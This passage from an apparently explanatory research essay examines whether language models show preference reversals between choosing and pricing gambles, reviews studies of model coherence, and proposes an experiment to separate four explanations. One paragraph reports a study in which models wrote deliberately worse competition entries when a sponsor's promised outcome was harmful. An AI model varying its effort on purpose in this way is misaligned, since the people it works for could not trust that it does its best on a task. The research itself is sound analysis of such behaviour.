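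Ge and colleagues used gambles similar but not identical to the classic ones, to reduce the risk that models had memorized the answers. The LessWrong experiment also used its own amounts, and each pricing question showed only one bet. To repeat the published result from memory, a model would have to recognize a single bet with a low chance of winning as the one people overprice. Recognition is therefore a less likely explanation for the prices, but a model could still recognize the pair in the choice questions, which show both bets.

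### Changing the gambles

An experimenter could separate recognition from weighting by disguising the gambles. They could be presented as business contracts, with new amounts in an invented currency. One option would still offer a good chance of a small gain and the other a poor chance of a large one. If the model gives the prize money more weight when setting prices, it should keep reversing, because the prizes and prices are still in the same units. If it was only recognizing the experiment, the reversals should become less common.

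A new story can also change a model's attitude to risk. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that a scenario's description is part of how a choice is framed for a model. It would therefore be better to use several stories, each with both the choice and pricing tasks. If a story only makes the model more cautious, the model should favor the P-bet more in both choices and prices. If the disguise stops the model from recognizing the task, the gap between the choice share and the pricing share should shrink in most of the stories.

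A capable model might see through the disguise, so the opposite test is useful too. This one keeps the famous wording but changes the bets so that weighting no longer predicts a reversal. With Slovic and colleagues' bets, for example, the experimenter could lower the $-bet's prize from $16 to $10:

| | Expected value | Price with a pricing exponent of .9 |
|---|---|---|
| **35/36 chance of $4** | $3.89 | $3.88 |
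| **11/36 chance of $10** | $3.06 | $2.68 |

The P-bet now has the higher price whether the model calculates expected value or gives money the extra weight from the earlier example. A model that still chose the P-bet but priced the $-bet higher would probably be repeating the published result.

Another test would use delayed payments, as Shubatt and Yang did to reproduce the reversal in people. A model is less likely to recognize this version because it is less famous. There is also no probability to multiply, and a model can't calculate the present value of a payment without assuming an interest rate. The experimenter should state the rate in both tasks. Otherwise, the model might reverse just because it used one rate when choosing and another when pricing.

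## Do the models' reversals show two stable procedures or unstable preferences?

The published figures slightly favor stable procedures over unstable preferences. When the four models in the gamble experiment reasoned more, their answers became much steadier, yet most of the gap between choices and prices remained. We would expect this from a model that had one steady procedure for choosing and another for pricing. But a model that priced many of the bets equally could produce the same averages, and three prompt formats are too few to show how much the answers depend on wording.

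### Four explanations and their predictions

At least four explanations fit a model that tends to choose the P-bet but price the $-bet higher:

- **One preference with noise.** The model values one bet more than the other, and random error affects each answer.
- **Two stable procedures.** The model has a steady way of choosing and a different, equally steady way of pricing.
- **A mixture of coherent modes.** The model has several ways of responding, such as a cautious one and one that calculates expected value. Each mode ranks the bets consistently, but different calls can use different modes.
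- **No stable valuation.** The answers depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording or the order of the options, so the model has no steady ranking even within one task.

The two explanations make different predictions. In the last column, instead of a sum of money, the model gives the chance of winning a fixed prize that would be as good as each bet.

| | Same question in many separate calls | Paraphrases | Choice and prices in one session | Pricing in probabilities |
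|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One preference with noise** | *p* and *q* are on the same side of one half | The same bet stays ahead | The same bet stays ahead in both tasks | The same bet stays ahead |
| **Two stable procedures** | *p* and *q* are steady but can be on opposite sides | The gap between *p* and *q* keeps its direction | The conflict remains, whichever question comes first | The gap shrinks or changes direction if dollar prices give money extra weight |
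| **Mixture of coherent modes** | Prices form clusters, one for each mode | The modes stay the same, but their proportions may change | Answers agree within a session but differ between sessions | Answers still agree within a session |
| **No stable valuation** | Shares may look steady for one exact wording | Either bet can come out ahead in either task | Earlier questions and their order change the answers | No predictable direction |

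A mixture of modes can produce reversals across separate calls even if the preferences within each mode are consistent. The person with three moods, described earlier, reversed only because her answers could come from different moods. If she stayed in one mood for a whole session, her choices and prices would always agree. A model with modes like her moods would stop reversing if it answered all three questions in one session.

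Agreement within a session is ambiguous, though, because the model can see its earlier answers and may stick to the ranking they imply just to be consistent. An experimenter can avoid this problem by asking the model to choose between two bets and to price two unrelated ones. If sessions with cautious choices also tend to have cautious prices, the model can't be copying a ranking from one pair to the other, so a mode that lasts through the session is a better explanation.

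### Hundreds of answers from one respondent

Experimenters rarely collect enough answers from one person to check O'Donoghue and colleagues' same-side condition. People who answer repeatedly, like Loomes and Pogrebna's participants, can get bored or remember their earlier answers.

A model in a stateless call does neither. Andrews similarly notes that tests of rationality in general are limited by how many questions a person can be asked, while a model can answer huge numbers of them cheaply. An experimenter can therefore estimate *p* and *q* for a single model on each pair of bets and check whether the condition holds for that pair.

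O'Donoghue and colleagues wrote the condition for people, so applying it to a model extends their work and is not a published result. The gamble experimenter's example, with *p* at .80 and *q* at .35, fails the condition because one share is above one half and the other is below.

But with only ten answers per question, such a failure could easily be due to chance. A fair coin gives at least eight heads in ten flips about 5% of the time, and a *q* of .35 is only about one standard error below one half. A failure is convincing only if both shares differ from one half by more than chance would explain. With 100 prices for each bet, a true *q* of .35 would produce such a difference about 90% of the time. A true *q* of .40 would do so at the same rate with about 200 prices for each bet.

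The condition also depends on how the errors are distributed. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that if errors only have to average zero, one stable preference can produce any combination of *p* and *q*. Suppose the P-bet is worth 50 cents more to a model. In 70% of price comparisons, an error of $1 favors the $-bet, and in the other 30%, an error of $2.33 favors the P-bet. The errors average out to zero, but the P-bet gets the higher price only 30% of the time.

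Hundreds of prices would reveal this, because the P-bet's average price would be higher than the $-bet's even though its price is usually lower. Plotting all the prices would show whether they are distributed symmetrically, rather than leaving that as an assumption, and whether they form the clusters expected from a mixture.

### Is a model an individual or a population?

The same-side condition applies to one individual, and a model may not count as one. Every call runs the same program with the same learned parameters, and its answers differ mostly because of random sampling, but the model learned from text by many people who disagreed with one another. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) compares a model to a parliament whose members hold different views, where each answer reflects their combined weight.

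Under O'Donoghue and colleagues' looser limits for a group, the example of *p* = .80 and *q* = .35 still fails if noise is unrelated to preferences, because *q* must then be at least .40. It passes if the two may be related, because the minimum is then .30.

Those limits assume that both prices come from the same person. In separate calls to a model, they can come from different modes, so a mixture has a limit of its own. Suppose the modes have no noise and appear in the same proportions in both tasks:

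1. The modes that prefer the P-bet make up a share *p* of all calls.
2. Two independent pricing calls both use modes from this group with probability *p*².
3. Every mode in the group values the P-bet more than the $-bet. Comparing a P-bet price from one of them with a $-bet price from another must therefore favor the P-bet at least half the time.
4. So *q* is at least *p*²/2.

With *p* at .80, *q* must be at least .32 under a mixture, so a *q* of .35 is allowed. The example therefore counts against one noisy preference, but not against a mixture. If the model always chose the P-bet, the minimum would rise to .5, and a *q* well below that would rule out this kind of mixture too.

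There is no such limit if the question itself changes the proportions. Choice questions might bring out a cautious mode and pricing questions a calculating one. In separate calls, the results would look exactly like those of two stable procedures. Only a shared session could reveal the difference, because the mode used for the first question might carry over to the next.

For a business that sends each question separately, it hardly matters whether the model is one respondent or many, because the conflicting answers cause the same trouble. Researchers trying to explain the conflict would do best to measure which it is. If answers about unrelated bets correlate more strongly within a session than between sessions, the model is behaving like a population. Andrews suggests giving the model one role, such as forecaster or investor, for each batch of questions, because tests of coherence assume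 that the answers come from a single agent. A fixed role might reduce the number of modes, but not necessarily to one.

### What the published averages contain

The part of the inconsistency rate beyond the minimum disagreement, |*p* − *q*|, depends on how steady the answers are:

inconsistency beyond the minimum = 2 × (smaller share) × (1 − larger share)

For the example with *p* at .80 and *q* at .35, this is 2 × .35 × .20 = .14. If *p* rose to .95 and *q* stayed the same, the result would fall to .035, even though the gap between the shares would grow from .45 to .60.

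| Average across the four models, in points | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4 | 30.7 | −17.7 |
| Minimum disagreement | 34.2 | 27.1 | −7.1 |
| Inconsistency beyond the minimum | 14.2 | 3.6 | −10.6 |
| Signed gap, *p* − *q* | 29.4 | 20.1 | −9.3 |

(The last two rows and the last column are arithmetic from the published averages.)

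With more reasoning, the part beyond the minimum fell by three quarters, while the minimum fell by a fifth and the signed gap by about a third. If reasoning had only removed random error from one stable preference, both shares should have moved toward the same end of the scale. The gap should then have closed as the answers became steadier, but about two thirds of it remained.

This counts against one noisy preference, but steadier choices alone could have had a similar effect. Suppose a model's price comparisons stay evenly split, so *q* is .5, while *p* rises from .8 to 1. The inconsistency beyond the minimum falls from 20 points to zero, and the gap grows from 30 points to 50. The model could still have one stable preference, which its choices came to reflect accurately while its prices stayed noisy. In the newer human experiments that O'Donoghue and colleagues analyzed, choices were roughly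 twice as variable as valuations, so there is no general reason to expect prices to be noisier. Repeated calls would show whether choices or prices are noisier in a given model.

Having only ten answers per question also distorts the breakdown. Chance gaps inflate the minimum but tend to cancel out in the average signed gap, so the part beyond the minimum looks too small.

The signed gap also limits how large this distortion can be, because the average size of the gaps can't be smaller than their signed average. The true minimum was therefore roughly 29.4 to 34.2 points at the lowest settings and 20.1 to 27.1 at the highest. That leaves 14.2 to 19.0 points of other inconsistency at the lowest settings and 3.6 to 10.6 at the highest. The answers did become steadier, but this remaining inconsistency may have fallen by much less than three quarters.

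Even perfectly measured averages couldn't tell us how many pairs fail the same-side condition. Here are two imaginary sets of 1,000 pairs, both of which would reproduce every figure in the "highest reasoning setting" column:

| Number of pairs in which the model... | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| always chooses the P-bet and always prices the $-bet higher | 236 | 0 |
| always chooses the $-bet and always prices the P-bet higher | 35 | 0 |
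| always chooses the P-bet and always prices the bets equally | 0 | 472 |
| always chooses the $-bet and always prices the bets equally | 0 | 70 |
| nearly always favors the same bet in both tasks | 729 | 458 |
| **fails the same-side condition** | **271** | **0** |

In Set A, the model has two stable procedures that conflict in more than a quarter of the pairs. In Set B, its choices never conflict with its bids, because either choice is consistent when two bets are priced equally. The real results probably lie between these cases. Listing *p*, *q* and the number of ties for each of the 28 pairs and four models would show where they lie, without any new model calls.

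### How steady are choices within one format?

Language models seem to have at least some stable valuations, because a ranking fitted to some of their choices predicts the others well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes in four areas, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. They fitted one ranking for each model in each area, and the rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. The lowest figure for any model and area was 88.9%.

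That is good evidence of stable choices, but weaker evidence about close calls, such as the choice between the two bets in a reversal pair, which are close by design. If nine tenths of the choices were easy and the ranking predicted 99% of them, its overall accuracy would be about 94% even if the remaining choices were random.

The rankings also had little influence outside the choice task. Zhou and Ackerman asked the models to write competition entries (essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations) and told them what a sponsor would fund if they won. A panel of judge models compared the entries without seeing the sponsor's promise. Entries written for an outcome near the top of the model's own ranking beat entries written for one near the bottom only 51.2% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance.

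The models could have done better work, since a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons against the same prompt without it. They also took the sponsor into account, writing worse when the promised outcome was harmful. So a model can answer choice questions in a consistent way that doesn't carry over to its other behavior. The two-procedures explanation requires a similar separation, but between choosing and pricing rather than between choosing and writing.

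Chawla and colleagues doubt that one ranking describes even the choices. They had seven open models compare every pair among 50 items in four subjects. The questions were which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is bigger and which isotope has the longer half-life. If the answers came from a single ranking with independent noise, then whenever A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A should beat C at a rate no lower than the higher of those two rates.

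Three consistent rankings in equal proportions can break this rule:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Choices violate transitivity if, for example, A beats B two thirds of the time and B beats C two thirds of the time, but A beats C only one third of the time. For nearly every model and subject, Chawla and colleagues found larger violations than a single noisy ranking could explain. They still found violations when they kept the wording and option order fixed, so sensitivity to those details wasn't the whole cause.

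They then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings and tested it on pairs they had left out. In most cases, the mixture predicted the answers at least as well as a single ranking. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for three of the four subjects, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost five for the runaway-car dilemmas. The higher counts are less certain because, in tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but was less accurate with five.

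A model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values. In the comparisons of city size, two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings, which together made up about 41% of the mixture, put Denver third among the 50 cities, while the main ranking put it 41st. This looks more like confusion about a fact than a difference in values. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that related errors across comparisons could look like a mixture, and that they have no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist inside the models.

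The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A single ranking can predict which option usually wins in most comparisons but be wrong about exactly how often it wins. With enough repetitions, even small errors of this kind become detectable. The studies also tested different models on different subjects.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests whether a model's choices remain sensible when the options change. It uses 100 sequences of seven outcomes, each ordered from worst to best, and compares every outcome with the same 30 outside statements. As an outcome improves, a model should choose it over a given statement at least as often. Across 16 model configurations, this held at every step in an average of only 59.5% of the sequences, ranging from 10.1% for an untuned base model to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

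The test is strict because a single small dip makes a whole sequence fail, and the overall trend usually went in the right direction. But random error doesn't seem to be the main problem. Ajayi and colleagues report that the models usually gave nearly the same answer each time a question was repeated, yet their answers to different questions were inconsistent. When the models saw two outcomes from the same set side by side, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. When they compared each outcome separately with an outside statement, they could still choose the worse outcome more often than the better one.

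When a model prices bets, it also judges each one separately, comparing it with money instead of with the other bet. A model could therefore consistently choose one bet when it sees both, yet consistently price the other higher. Asking the same question many times would not reveal this.

More reasoning made all three sizes of GPT-5.4 more coherent in this test. The smallest model's score rose from 25.3% to 58.2%, the middle one's from 54.1% to 74.3%, and the largest one's from 41.3% to 58.6%. But GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with more reasoning.

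Given these studies, models probably have some stable valuations, at least for choices. But the studies also suggest that one ranking fits many comparisons and fails when the options are close or when each is compared with something else. None of the three studies asked models to choose between gambles or to price them.

### Preferences that the question creates

If, as Slovic holds, people often construct a preference while answering, looking for one true ranking may be a mistake. According to O'Donoghue and colleagues, researchers on preference reversals typically go further and conclude that people have no stable preferences to uncover.

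A language model asked about an unfamiliar bet has no stored price to look up, so it has to produce one from the prompt and whatever it learned in training. On this view, we shouldn't ask which of its answers shows what it really prefers.

But something constructed on the spot can still be stable. A calculator doesn't store the product of 4,817 and 36, yet it gives the same answer every time. Likewise, if a model always bases its prices on the prize and its choices on the odds, we can predict both answers, and someone could exploit the difference between them. The model then has stable dispositions, even if it has no ranking independent of the question.

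People also seem to use two stable procedures, to some extent. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants valued $-bets consistently, even though those values had little to do with their choices. But the two procedures apparently aren't always separate. In the newer experiments, O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate that the preferences behind people's choices and valuations had a correlation of at least .31 to .42 in the middle half of the groupings.

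However, the reply explains nothing if every exact wording counts as its own procedure, because any model with repeatable answers would then have thousands of stable procedures. Ajayi and colleagues raise a similar objection to fitted rankings. They argue that a formula matching a fixed set of choices is easy to find, and should be judged by whether it extends to new cases. A pricing procedure should therefore count as stable only if it also predicts prices for new bets and new wordings. By that standard, stability is a matter of degree, and an experiment can measure where a model falls between "two stable procedures" and "no stable valuation".

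### An experiment to separate the four explanations

An experimenter could start with 24 new pairs of gambles, presented as business contracts that pay in an invented currency. One contract might have an 87% chance of paying 460 units (expected value 400), and the other a 23% chance of paying 1,913 (expected value 440). The $-bet should have the higher expected value in half of the pairs and the P-bet in the other half, by about 10% each time. With a difference this large, a model that calculates expected value would not price the two bets equally. The experimenter could add six pairs in which one contract is simply better, to check that the model understands the questions.

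The main part would use stateless calls. For each of the 24 pairs, the model would answer five questions:

- which contract it prefers
- the lowest price at which it would sell each contract (two questions)
- what chance of winning 2,000 units would be as good as each contract (two questions)

Each question would get 200 calls, 40 for each of five wordings. Half of the choice questions would list the P-bet first, and half of the other questions would mention the prize before the probability. The experimenter should keep the same role in every prompt and leave the model's normal randomness on. Without it, repeated calls would mostly return the same answer, which would hide any noise or mixture.

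In the second part, a model would make one choice and give two prices in the same session. For each pair of contracts, there would be 96 sessions in which the choice and the prices were both for that pair, and another 96 in which the choice was for that pair but the prices were for contracts from a different pair. The choice would come first in half the sessions and last in the other half. The experimenter would also balance the order of the two prices and the order of the contracts in the choice.

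Leaving out the six checks, this comes to about 38,000 calls for one model at one reasoning setting, compared with 3,240 in the original experiment. The results would bear on the explanations as follows:

- **One preference with noise** would be in trouble if many pairs failed the same-side condition and the prices were roughly symmetric. If the test wrongly failed at most 5% of pairs, five or more failures in 24 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, assuming the pairs were independent.
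- **No stable valuation** would gain support if changing the wording often changed which bet came out ahead within a single task. Forty calls per wording are enough to tell a share of .3 from one of .7.
- **A mixture of coherent modes** would gain support if choosing the P-bet went along with pricing unrelated P-bets higher in the same session. If the choices split about evenly, the 2,304 mixed sessions could detect a difference of about six percentage points.
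- **Two stable procedures** would be the best explanation if the conflict survived every wording and both orders, with no such link between unrelated bets. The answers in probabilities would then help show whether the pricing procedure depends on money.

The experimenter should write down these criteria in advance and run all the calls on one fixed version of each model. The answer could differ between models, so averaging across them could hide the differences.

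The matched human group could consist of 400 adults, each answering questions about six of the 24 pairs. Each pair would then have 100 respondents, about the average in the earlier experiments that O'Donoghue and colleagues collected. Like the models, the participants would read about imaginary contracts, with no money at stake. Over two sittings, each person would make each choice and price each contract four times, giving 72 answers in total. The experimenter could then compare people's signed gap with that in the stateless calls, and how often people contradicted themselves with how often the models did in the shared sessions.
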